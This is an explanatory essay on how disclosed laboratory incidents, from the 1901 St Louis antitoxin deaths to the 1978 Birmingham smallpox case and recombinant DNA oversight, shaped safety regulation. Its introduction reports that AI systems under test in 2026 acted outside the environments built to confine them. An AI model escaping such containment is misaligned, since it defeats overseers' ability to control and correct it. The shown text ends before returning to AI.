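# How disclosed laboratory incidents have shaped safety regulation, and what this implies for AI containment incidents

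## What is a laboratory incident, and when has one changed the rules?

Laboratories study things that can hurt people, such as microbes, toxins, explosive or poisonous chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sometimes one of these hazards escapes, or staff break the rules meant to contain it. Governments have responded to some of these incidents with new laws and to others with guidelines, but they have not acted on most of them. This history matters now because in 2026 AI developers disclosed that systems under test had acted outside the environments built to confine them, and governments had to decide how to respond. Biology, genetic engineering and chemistry offer the longest record of what follows such disclosures, though it is incomplete because most incidents never become public.

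### Terms

A laboratory incident is an event in research, testing or small-scale production in which a hazard escapes control or someone breaks a safety rule. Containment means the physical, procedural or technical barriers that keep a hazard inside the place where people study it. In a microbiology laboratory, the primary barrier is usually a ventilated cabinet in which the worker handles the microbe, and the secondary barrier is the room and building around it. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) calls an escape "internal" if the microbe gets past the cabinet but stays in the laboratory, and "external" if it reaches the world outside. It counts infections of laboratory workers separately.

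A near miss is a failure of control that could have caused harm but did not. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) describes one from 2004 and 2005, when a private company sent thousands of laboratories kits to test whether they could identify strains of influenza. The company had mistakenly filled the kits with the strain that caused the 1957 pandemic, to which most younger people had no immunity. There were no known infections.

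An incident is disclosed when people outside the responsible organisation learn of it, whoever tells them. This often happens late and by accident. In 2004 workers at Boston University caught tularaemia, a dangerous bacterial disease, from what they took to be a harmless strain. The press covered the case because the university had delayed its report to the authorities, and Manheim and Lewis think a prompt report would have drawn almost no attention.

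Attribution means establishing which laboratory, and which failure in it, caused an incident. Some incidents are never attributed. An influenza strain that had circulated around 1950 reappeared in 1977 and infected millions of people. Researchers are now nearly certain that human action reintroduced it, but they do not know whether it came from a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a weapons programme.

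Accidents, rule breaches and deliberate releases should be distinguished because they call for different remedies. In 2004, a Russian researcher, Antonina Presnyakova, died after accidentally pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus. Better equipment or training might have prevented the accident. Breaches call for enforcement, even when they cause no harm, as when researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison conducted Ebola research in 2005 and 2006 at a lower level of containment than it required. The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them, were a crime. Investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory, so *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023) also classes the attack as a lapse in laboratory security. Background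 checks might prevent such a theft, but safety training would not.

### How outsiders control a laboratory

Microbiologists grade a laboratory's rooms and working practices by biosafety level, from 1 to 4. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and safety cabinets, for microbes of moderate danger such as *Salmonella*. At level 3, for serious diseases that people can catch by breathing, air flows inward and staff enter through two sets of doors. Level 4 is for often fatal diseases with no reliable treatment, such as Ebola, and staff work in sealed suits or through sealed cabinets. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites a count of 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011, while the United States alone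 had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008. Microbiologists grade the microbes themselves on a separate scale, the risk group.

A biosafety level is a standard, and whether anyone outside the laboratory enforces it depends on the form of oversight. The weakest form is a professional norm, where the only penalty is the disapproval of colleagues. Guidelines tied to funding are stronger because the funder can withdraw its money, but they do not apply to laboratories without that funding. A reporting duty requires the laboratory to tell an authority when something goes wrong, but does not by itself give that authority the power to stop the work.

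That power comes from licensing and inspection. In Canada, more than 1,000 licensed facilities work with human pathogens and toxins, and the law requires them to report incidents without delay (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). The United States licenses more narrowly. Its Federal Select Agent Program regulates "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that the government considers especially dangerous. The program had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access to these agents, and in 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access.

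The American programme also shows how licensing can lead to criminal liability, the strongest form of oversight. An organisation that seriously breaks the rules can volunteer for a supervised plan of corrections. Officials can also suspend or revoke its registration, refer it to investigators who can seek fines, or notify the FBI of a possible crime. In 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations, but they sent 14 matters to the FBI. A rule is binding if an authority can penalise people for breaking it, so a guideline is not binding, however closely people follow it.

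According to Ross and Harper, most countries do not require accidental breaches to be recorded or reported.

### How common incidents are, and how few become public

Robert Pike, an American microbiologist, produced the best-known early counts of laboratory infections. He and his colleague S. Edward Sulkin surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Only about a third of those infections had appeared in print. By 1976 Pike had combined surveys with published reports to gather 3,921 cases from around the world, including 164 deaths. Brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock, was the most common. Fewer than one in five cases resulted from a recognized accident. Pike's total depends on who answered the questionnaires and what they remembered, and it is weighted heavily towards the United States. It also can't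 be used to calculate an infection rate, because nobody knew how many people were doing such work.

Blacksell and colleagues searched only public sources, namely the medical literature and three online collections, for reports in English, Chinese and German from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 infected people, eight deaths and 16 pathogen escapes. They attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. Their search excluded exposures that infected nobody, which removes most near misses, and they warn that published reports probably lean towards severe cases. An infection from the laboratory is also hard to tell from an ordinary one when the disease is already spreading in the community.

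The number of infections a review counts depends heavily on how the reviewer defines the categories. One of the 16 escapes, from a vaccine plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, led to 10,528 brucellosis infections, none of which is included in the 309.

Ross and Harper point out that Pike's 3,921 and the recent 309 are not comparable, because the earlier researchers asked laboratory staff directly about accidents that had gone unreported. Laboratories may have become much safer, but these figures don't establish it. Even reviews of published reports disagree. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice the 309 for a period only three years longer. Three more years can hardly explain that difference, so much of it probably comes from what the reviewers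 found and chose to include.

Manheim and Lewis looked more narrowly at events since 1975 involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. They listed 71, including deliberate uses and some cases in which nobody fell ill. Their search was not systematic and drew on government reports, press stories and documents that campaigners had obtained under freedom of information law. The list contains errors (one 1978 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease appears twice, and smallpox is listed as a bacterium), so the exact total deserves little weight. The small overlap with an earlier review of the medical literature, which had picked up only three of the 71 events, is more informative. Many entries also fall in the years 2003 to 2006, the period that one campaign group, the Sunshine Project, happened to ask universities about.

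Anonymous surveys and compulsory reporting give some idea of what these lists miss. Manheim and Lewis note that three laboratory infections in Belgium were publicly known when researchers ran an anonymous survey covering 2007 to 2012. The survey found between 74 and 95 more.

Published and reported infections can also be compared in Canada. Blacksell and colleagues found three published Canadian infections from 2000 to 2021. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), which drew on reports required by law, describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) extends the period to 2024 and counts 1,058 people involved in exposures. Of these, 36 had a confirmed or suspected infection, or antibodies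 that pointed to one. For each person who may have been infected, about 28 others were exposed with no apparent infection, and hardly any of those exposures would appear in a medical journal.

American figures are similar. Laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents in 2024, and none caused illness. The Federal Select Agent Program defines a release as any exposure of a worker or any escape past the primary barrier, even one that stays in the room. The programme dates from 2003 but did not publish annual statistics until June 2016, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). Outsiders can seldom identify a particular event from such totals. More than a dozen entries in Manheim and Lewis's list come from reports to Congress that do not name the laboratory.

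Historians can study only the laboratory incidents that came to light, and those were often the deadly or scandalous ones. The total number of incidents is unknown, so nobody can say what share of them led to a new rule.

### Telling whether an incident caused a rule

Political scientists have two standard terms for describing when an incident might change policy. Thomas Birkland defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. John Kingdon's "policy window" is a short period in which change becomes possible because a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Either a disaster or an election can open the window. According to Kingdon, the proposal has usually been around for years before it is linked to the problem. Researchers dispute whether focusing events have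 the effects attributed to them.

If proposals do wait for their moment, then the fact that a law came soon after a disaster proves little. Four checks help:

- Was the rule already in draft? If so, the incident can at most have hurried it along or changed its details.
- Does the text address the failure that occurred? A law written in response to a burst pipe ought to have something to say about pipes, or at least about what was in them.
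- Did the people who made the decision cite the event? This is the weakest check, since politicians readily cite a fresh disaster in support of a bill they already wanted.
- Did similar places that had no such event adopt the same rule anyway? If they did, the cause probably lies in something the places had in common.

The Flixborough explosion is a good case to try these on because its dates are unusually clear, although it happened at a full-scale chemical works and so was not a laboratory incident. On 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at a plant near the English village of Flixborough that made an ingredient of nylon. Engineers had fitted the pipe to bypass a cracked reactor without properly calculating whether it would hold. Cyclohexane, a highly flammable liquid, escaped as a cloud of vapour, which caught fire and exploded, killing 28 workers. The Health and Safety at Work Act, still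 the foundation of British workplace safety law, became law eight weeks later, on 31 July. The explosion did not lead to the Act, but the timing makes it easy to assume that it did.

The drafting history rules that out. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety law. The committee reported in 1972 and recommended replacing a tangle of separate statutes with one general law and one national authority. A Conservative government introduced a bill along those lines in January 1974, but the bill lapsed when the government called an election. The Labour government that followed introduced another within weeks. The House of Commons debated the principle of the Labour bill in April, two months before the explosion.

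The Flixborough explosion may have made the bill harder to oppose in its last weeks, but it did not produce the Act. The Act's text is further evidence of this. It places general duties on employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Its purposes include controlling dangerous substances, but it does not limit how much cyclohexane a site may hold or require companies to tell the government about large stores of it. Members of Parliament did bring up Flixborough in the bill's remaining debates, as one would expect whether or not the disaster made any difference. The United States passed a broad workplace safety law in 1970, and Denmark passed one in 1975, without a comparable disaster in either country.

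The case that the explosion changed the rules is much stronger for the later rules on major hazards. Officials had worried about large stores of dangerous chemicals before 1974, but no bill on the subject was before Parliament. After the explosion, the new safety authority appointed an expert committee on major hazards, which proposed in 1976 that any site holding more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance should have to notify the authorities. This addressed what had gone wrong at Flixborough far more directly than the Act did. The comparison with other countries is less clear here, because the European Community adopted its own major-hazard law in 1982 after a different accident, at Seveso in Italy, and Britain would have had to follow it anyway. It is fair to credit Flixborough with Britain's early start, though the notification rules did not arrive until 1982, eight years after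 the explosion.

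## What did deaths outside the laboratory change?

The Flixborough explosion killed people who worked at the plant. When a laboratory's mistake kills people outside it, the political pressure may be greater, because they never agreed to the risk and usually did not know of it. Such deaths are also harder to hide, since the victims end up in hospitals that the laboratory does not control. Laboratory mistakes killed outsiders in St Louis in 1901, in London in 1973 and in Birmingham in 1978. The St Louis deaths helped produce a federal law within nine months. The London deaths led to a voluntary scheme, and binding rules came only after the Birmingham case, which involved a laboratory approved under that scheme.

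### St Louis and Camden, 1901

Around 1900 doctors treated diphtheria, a throat infection that killed many children, with antitoxin from horses. Producers injected a horse with growing doses of diphtheria bacteria, drew its blood and bottled the serum, whose antibodies neutralised the toxin in a patient. Other bacteria could contaminate the serum at any stage. According to *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), local producers worked without central or uniform controls. One of them, the St Louis health department, took serum from a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim.

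In the autumn of 1901 the horse Jim contracted tetanus. The department destroyed him, but some of his serum still reached patients, and 13 children died. A commission traced the deaths to vials dated 30 September. It found that Henry Taylor, the janitor who had bottled the serum, did not fully understand that it was poisonous, and that Dr Ravold, the bacteriologist, knew it was but failed to make sure it was destroyed. The commission called for both men to be dismissed, according to an article by Ross DeHovitz quoted in US Deadly Events' *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis, MO*. Ravold later became president of the city's medical society.

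Soon after the St Louis deaths, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus following smallpox vaccination. The local board of health denied that the vaccine was to blame. But commercial firms sold vaccine across the country, so parents far from Camden had reason to worry.

The Biologics Control Act became law on 1 July 1902. It required anyone who made vaccines, serums or antitoxins for sale across state lines to hold a federal licence and renew it every year, according to *1902 Biologics Control Act*, a short history by USP, the body that publishes American drug standards. Federal officers could inspect the premises. Each package had to carry the maker's name, licence number and an expiry date. Violators could be fined $500 or imprisoned for a year. The government's Hygienic Laboratory enforced the Act, and the laboratory's measure of antitoxin strength soon entered the national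 book of drug standards.

The case that the deaths caused this law is fairly strong. The historian Ramunas Kondratas, whom the FDA cites in its account, found that doctors and journalists had voiced concern about these products before 1901 but that nobody had acted. So apparently no bill was already under way, whereas one had been before Flixborough. But Germany and France had put antitoxin under state control in the 1890s without a comparable disaster, which suggests that the United States would have regulated it eventually even without the deaths.

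The text of the Act fits the Camden case better than the St Louis one. The Act covered trade between states, so it probably would not have applied to the antitoxin that killed the 13 children in St Louis, which the city's health department had made for use in the city.

Established manufacturers supported the law, so Congress had little reason to hesitate. Their motives were most likely commercial. The deaths had frightened parents away from products the firms depended on, and a federal licence was a way to win them back. Large companies such as Parke-Davis in Detroit and H. K. Mulford in Philadelphia also already had the laboratories and trained staff that an inspector would look for, while many of their smaller competitors did not.

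### London, 1973

By 1973 smallpox reached Britain only when travellers brought it in, but some British laboratories still kept the virus. On 28 February a 23-year-old technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, who worked on fungi, visited the school's poxvirus laboratory. She watched staff harvest smallpox virus from infected eggs on an open bench. She fell ill on 11 March, and St Mary's Hospital put her in a general ward with suspected glandular fever. Nobody thought of smallpox until 22 March, when a friend from her laboratory took scrapings from her skin and an electron microscope revealed a poxvirus.

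By then she had infected Thomas Hurley and his wife, who had been visiting the patient in the next bed. Health officials took another 12 days to trace the couple, and both died. A nurse who had looked after them had a mild case. *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's history of the eradication campaign, describes these events in detail.

The government promised a public inquiry and appointed a barrister, P. J. Cox, to lead it. It began taking evidence in June 1973, according to Hansard (1973), the official record of Parliament. Cox found an overcrowded, poorly equipped laboratory that kept its frozen smallpox virus in a corridor. But Keith Dumbell, a smallpox specialist at St Mary's, testified that conditions in other London medical schools were much the same. Virologists protected themselves with vaccination and careful technique, which gave little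 protection to an unvaccinated visitor to a hospital ward.

Cox proposed a permanent committee of experts that would list the most dangerous pathogens, keep a public register of the laboratories working with them and write a code of practice. The committee would also have the power to stop hazardous work in any laboratory that ignored the code. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) reprints these recommendations, which are much stronger than what the government adopted.

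Before Cox reported, ministers set up a working party on dangerous pathogens in general, under the former Chief Medical Officer, Sir George Godber. In June 1974 Barbara Castle, the Secretary of State for Social Services, published the Cox report and accepted its main recommendations "in principle". In the same statement (Hansard, 1974), she welcomed an interim proposal from Godber's group that dropped the public register and the power to stop work, and instead had laboratories report their work voluntarily and in confidence.

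No complete list of British laboratories holding dangerous microbes existed, so Godber's group sent out a questionnaire. The group placed 39 pathogens in "Category A", the most dangerous class, and found that 115 establishments held at least one of them and 19 held smallpox virus. In its final report, in May 1975, the group argued that control could only be voluntary at first but that "the public has a right to expect powers of enforcement to exist".

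The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group first met in November 1975, more than two and a half years after the Hurleys died. A laboratory that wanted to hold a Category A pathogen was supposed to apply to the health department, which would ask the group for advice, but applying was voluntary. In the handbook that the group sent out in 1976, ministers merely "hope" that heads of laboratories will co-operate. By then the Health and Safety at Work Act placed general duties on universities, and inspectors could enforce them, but no rule required a laboratory to tell anyone that it held smallpox virus.

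### Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker was a 40-year-old medical photographer in the anatomy department of Birmingham University's medical school. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case of smallpox. Her doctor thought her rash was a reaction to a drug. On 24 August, hospital staff suspected smallpox and sent samples to the regional smallpox laboratory, which was on the floor below her studio. Professor Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, examined the samples that evening and identified a poxvirus.

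Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease from her and recovered, and her father died of a heart attack while under observation. Bedson took his own life in early September. More than 300 people went into quarantine.

The government asked R. A. Shooter, a professor of medical microbiology, to investigate. Four of the six members of his team also sat on the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which had approved the laboratory. Despite this conflict of interest, they severely criticised the group.

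Shooter concluded that the laboratory had not followed its own rules, which required staff to handle exposed smallpox virus only inside a safety cabinet in a small inner room. Because the cabinet was too small, staff sucked fluid off infected cultures on the open bench, sometimes 90 dishes in a session. They also went back and forth to an outer room to use the centrifuge, incubators and freezer, still wearing their gowns and gloves from smallpox work. In May 1978 Bedson obtained 22 more strains of the virus, and the pace of work rose perhaps tenfold as the laboratory hurried to finish before it gave up smallpox research at the end of the year.

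Two sets of inspectors had visited this laboratory. The advisory group's inspector spent half a day there in February 1976, when nobody was working in the smallpox room, and did not check the laboratory against Godber's code. It lacked the airlock, shower, changing room and double-ended steriliser that the code specified, but the group used its discretion and recommended approval, largely because Bedson, who was also a member of the group, was an experienced virologist with a reputation for care. The approval came with a request to seek fresh clearance if the staff or the work changed significantly. Both changed significantly, but nobody sought clearance, and nobody from the group returned to inspect the laboratory.

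The World Health Organization (WHO) inspected the laboratory in May 1978 and was more critical. Its inspectors had "considerable reservations" and reported that neither the facilities nor the practices met WHO recommendations. But WHO valued the research, which helped establish whether smallpox could survive in animals, and the laboratory was due to stop in seven months anyway. An official had written to Bedson before the visit that "the expected benefit of your work far exceeds the minimal risk". WHO sent its findings to Bedson but not to the university or the British government.

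The university might have caught the problem itself, but its committee on dangerous microbes had not met since February 1977. Bedson was responsible for the laboratory's safety, and he also chaired the committee that supervised him and belonged to the national group that approved his work.

The most telling failure was the lapse of a vaccination policy. After the London outbreak, virologists from several universities, including Birmingham, agreed on a code that recommended offering regular smallpox vaccination to everyone who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. Birmingham decided to do so in 1973, but the policy lapsed. Staff in the anatomy department could not remember being offered the vaccine, and Parker had last had it in 1966.

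### The disputed route, and the failed prosecution

Shooter's team had no doubt that the laboratory was the source of Parker's infection. Her virus was indistinguishable from Abid, a strain the laboratory had handled in late July, and no other known smallpox in the world could have infected her. But the team could not establish how the virus had reached her.

The investigators thought the virus had most likely reached Parker through the air. A service duct with badly fitting panels ran from the outer laboratory to a disused office above it, where Parker used the telephone several times a day. She made unusually many telephone orders on 25 July, and staff had worked with the Abid strain on that day and the day before. When investigators released harmless tracer particles in the laboratory, they recovered some in the office. The other leading possibility was that a colleague had carried the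 virus to her, perhaps on hands or clothes. This colleague regularly entered the outer laboratory and visited Parker at least once in the last week of July.

There are good reasons to doubt that the virus travelled through the duct. Shooter's team knew of no proven case in which smallpox had spread through the air from laboratory cultures, and some specialists doubted that ordinary work would release enough virus. The safety cabinet worked well, and when its fan was running and the door was shut, air flowed into the smallpox room rather than out of it. The tracer tests showed that particles could travel that route, but not that an infectious dose did. The investigators could not question Parker or Bedson, and the laboratory had closed before they could watch anyone at work. Their main argument for the duct was that it could explain why Parker alone fell ill, since few others used that telephone.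 But smallpox does not infect everyone it reaches, so this is at most suggestive.

Shooter delivered the report in December 1978, but the government did not publish it until July 1980. In the meantime, the Health and Safety Executive, which enforced the 1974 Act, had prosecuted the university. In a foreword to the report, the minister, Patrick Jenkin, wrote that he had published it as soon as he was assured that no legal obstacle remained. Some of the findings had come out earlier. A columnist in Medical Independent cites a January 1979 issue of the journal *Nature* that described the WHO inspectors' criticisms.

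The Birmingham magistrates dismissed the case. Witnesses had contested Shooter's account, and the university took the outcome as proof that it was in no way at fault. The magistrates gave no public reasons, so we cannot tell whether they doubted the source, doubted the route or thought the university had taken reasonable care. Jenkin did not take a side in the dispute over the facts, but said that it did not reduce the value of the report's recommendations on inspection and notification. This was sensible, because a rule can be justified on weaker evidence than a conviction requires.

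### The world's smallpox stocks

Parker's death led eight countries to demand vaccination certificates from all passengers arriving from the United Kingdom, and six more to demand them from people who had recently been in Birmingham. Health officials in developing countries, particularly in Africa, again called on laboratories to stop studying smallpox virus and destroy their stocks. In early 1979, WHO called one meeting to consider whether research on the live virus was still justified and another to press the remaining laboratories and their governments on safety.

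The number of laboratories known to hold the virus fell from 13 in 1978 to seven in 1979. By the end of 1981 there were four, in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa. British stocks went to the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta in 1982. South Africa, which had feared that political isolation would leave it unable to diagnose a new case, destroyed its stocks in December 1983 after Dumbell supplied non-infectious copies of fragments of the virus's DNA. The remaining known stocks were in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow, whose collection later moved to Siberia.

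Parker's death sped up the last and hardest part of a policy that was already working. By then the number had dropped from 75 in 1975, according to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the WHO history. In 1976 WHO's member states had asked laboratories to destroy any stocks they did not need, and the Birmingham laboratory was about to stop smallpox work as part of this effort.

The policy also worked without a binding international rule. WHO could ask and inspect, but could not compel a government to give up its virus. Persuasion was probably easier than it would be for most pathogens, because the disease had been eradicated and few laboratories had any use for the virus. But the policy relied on laboratories to know what they had. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, also from the WHO history, mentions several that declared in good faith that they held no smallpox virus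 and then found some. The same thing happened in 2014, when forgotten vials turned up in a US government laboratory.

### Why Birmingham led to binding rules

Shooter recommended that British law should require laboratories to notify the authorities before they held or handled Category A pathogens. The Health and Safety (Dangerous Pathogens) Regulations 1981 made this a legal requirement. The regulations required notice but not a licence, and a laboratory that kept a listed pathogen without notifying the Health and Safety Executive now risked prosecution.

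In the same year the government replaced the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group with the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, on which employers and workers had seats alongside scientists. Its chairman, David Tyrrell, had served on Shooter's team. The committee's first report, in 1983, sorted pathogens by risk and set out the containment each category needed. Pathogens that threatened only animals stayed under separate agricultural rules until after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in 2007.

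Smallpox killed two people in the 1973 London outbreak and one in the 1978 Birmingham outbreak, but only Birmingham led to binding rules. The number of deaths does not explain this difference, and neither does how quickly the source was found, since investigators soon traced both outbreaks to a laboratory.

A better explanation is that the voluntary scheme had already been tried. In 1973 it was reasonable to think that virologists had lacked clear guidance and would follow it once they had it. By 1978 they had a code, an advisory group and an inspection, yet the virus had escaped from a laboratory that the group had approved and one of its members ran. After that, it would have been hard to argue for another round of guidance. Godber had also said in 1975 that statutory powers should follow, so the proposal was ready, which broadly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

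The law had also changed. When the Hurleys died, Britain had no general safety statute that covered universities. The 1974 Act provided one, along with an inspectorate and a power to make detailed regulations, so ministers in 1981 did not need a new Act of Parliament. The Robens committee's reforms were not influenced by laboratory accidents, but they made it much easier for ministers to respond to one.

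Eradication also mattered, though probably more abroad than in Britain. In early 1973, a traveller brought smallpox to London only weeks before the laboratory outbreak, and the disease was still common in parts of Asia. By 1978, laboratories were the only known source left, so an escape threatened eradication, to which almost every country had contributed.

The Birmingham case most likely led the government to turn a vague intention into a rule. The government had made no regulations on compulsory notification in the three years between Godber's report and Parker's illness, but it made them within three years of her death. Godber had intended notification to become compulsory, so Britain might have required it in the early 1980s anyway.

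An earlier outbreak, in 1966, was by far the largest of the three but changed no rules, which shows how much rule changes depended on tracing an outbreak to a laboratory. A photographer who worked in the same studio that Parker later used caught a mild form of smallpox, and more than 70 people in the Midlands and Wales became infected. The laboratory downstairs was working with that form of the virus at the time. Nobody died, many people assumed that a traveller had brought the disease in, and neither the university nor the health authorities held a formal inquiry into the source. The head of the department asked two outside experts to look at the laboratory, and they were satisfied with its precautions. Twelve years later, Shooter's team thought it likely that the virus had come from the laboratory.

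## Why was recombinant DNA regulated before any accident?

In Britain, binding rules on dangerous pathogens came only after smallpox had escaped from two laboratories and killed three people. During the same years, American biologists accepted restrictions on a new technique, recombinant DNA, that was not known to have injured anyone. They did so because colleagues who understood the technique made their worries public, and because one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded much of the research and could attach conditions to its money. Those conditions did not apply to private companies, and people still disagree about whether scientists should have settled the matter largely among themselves.

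### The technique

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining a piece of DNA from one organism to a piece from another. One of the pieces is often a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its chromosome. Scientists put the combined loop into a bacterium, which copies the loop, including the foreign gene, every time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which commonly lives in the human gut.

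Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists move genes between species that rarely if ever exchange them in nature. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the foreign DNA at less than a thousandth of the resulting organism's total. But nobody could say with confidence what the new organisms would do.

### A student describes her experiment

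In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg's group hoped to learn how. Millions of people had also received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccine, apparently without harm.

That June, Mertz took a course on handling animal cells at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where she described her plan during a class discussion of safety. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that *E. coli* carrying cancer genes might settle in people's intestines and spread, and he telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack told Berg he should at least use a carrier that could not grow in gut bacteria.

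Berg initially saw no real danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). But some scientists he consulted thought he should wait until they knew more, and by the end of the year he had postponed the experiment. As an undergraduate, Mertz had attended a class on the social consequences of manipulating genes, and she decided that she did not want to help develop genetic engineering. In 1972 she joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, but sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria.

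Berg and Mertz stopped because a colleague disapproved, not because any authority had told them to. A colleague's disapproval is a weak form of oversight, and in this case it restrained only one laboratory.

### From a private objection to a public appeal

In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, but they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Berg compared taking fewer precautions to Russian roulette, while Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save.

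Berg then had his own staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. None had fallen ill, and some may have got them from polio vaccine, but the result suggests that the virus was getting past ordinary laboratory precautions.

Meanwhile, the technique had become much easier. Mertz and a colleague had shown that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA cut with it. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Cohen wanted to keep this quiet until they had published, but Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting.

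Two researchers in the audience asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. After about half an hour of discussion on the last morning, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also voted to publish their request, and *Science* printed Singer and Söll's letter that September.

The Academy put Berg in charge. By then he had reason to doubt that private restraint would be enough. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists asking for plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

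In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The first category affected the work of two of the 11 signatories, Boyer and Cohen. The group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

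NIH established the committee on 7 October, less than three months later. Breaking the moratorium carried no penalty, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. It is much easier to show that the Berg letter caused these steps than that the Flixborough explosion caused a law, because the signatories asked for a specific committee and got it, and NIH later traced its guidelines to their request. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how to respond to the same letter.

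### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen the scientists, most of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, they had nobody else to turn to.

The scientists struggled to agree. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, with precautions for each class. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, feared that these precautions would become law. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without them. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which members of the group had handled microbes that cause epidemics, and they admitted having too little experience. The group on animal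 viruses initially thought that existing precautions for tumour viruses would suffice for most experiments. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, dissented because he wanted colleagues to develop safer carriers first.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, urged colleagues to use bacteria, plasmids and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This "biological containment" developed the idea behind Pollack's advice to Berg in 1971. This approach also made it easier to let work resume, since safety would no longer depend only on the room and the worker's technique.

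On the third evening, a panel of lawyers gave the scientists another reason to agree. One lawyer described the lawsuits that could follow an injury and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves.

The organisers spent that night drafting a statement, and the next day the participants approved it with only four or five votes against. Watson, Lederberg and Cohen were among the dissenters, and Cohen protested that he could not support a statement whose wording he had not seen. The statement allowed most work to resume, with stricter precautions for experiments of greater estimated hazard, but deferred the most dangerous experiments. A day later the NIH advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Scientists who disregarded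 it still faced no sanction, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976).

### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH took 16 months to turn the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Most critics of a 1975 draft thought it was too lax, and the version that NIH (1976) announced on 23 June 1976 was stricter than the statement it replaced. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that, because the hazards were conjectural, containment should start high and come down only when evidence justified it.

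The Guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, much like today's biosafety levels 1 to 4.

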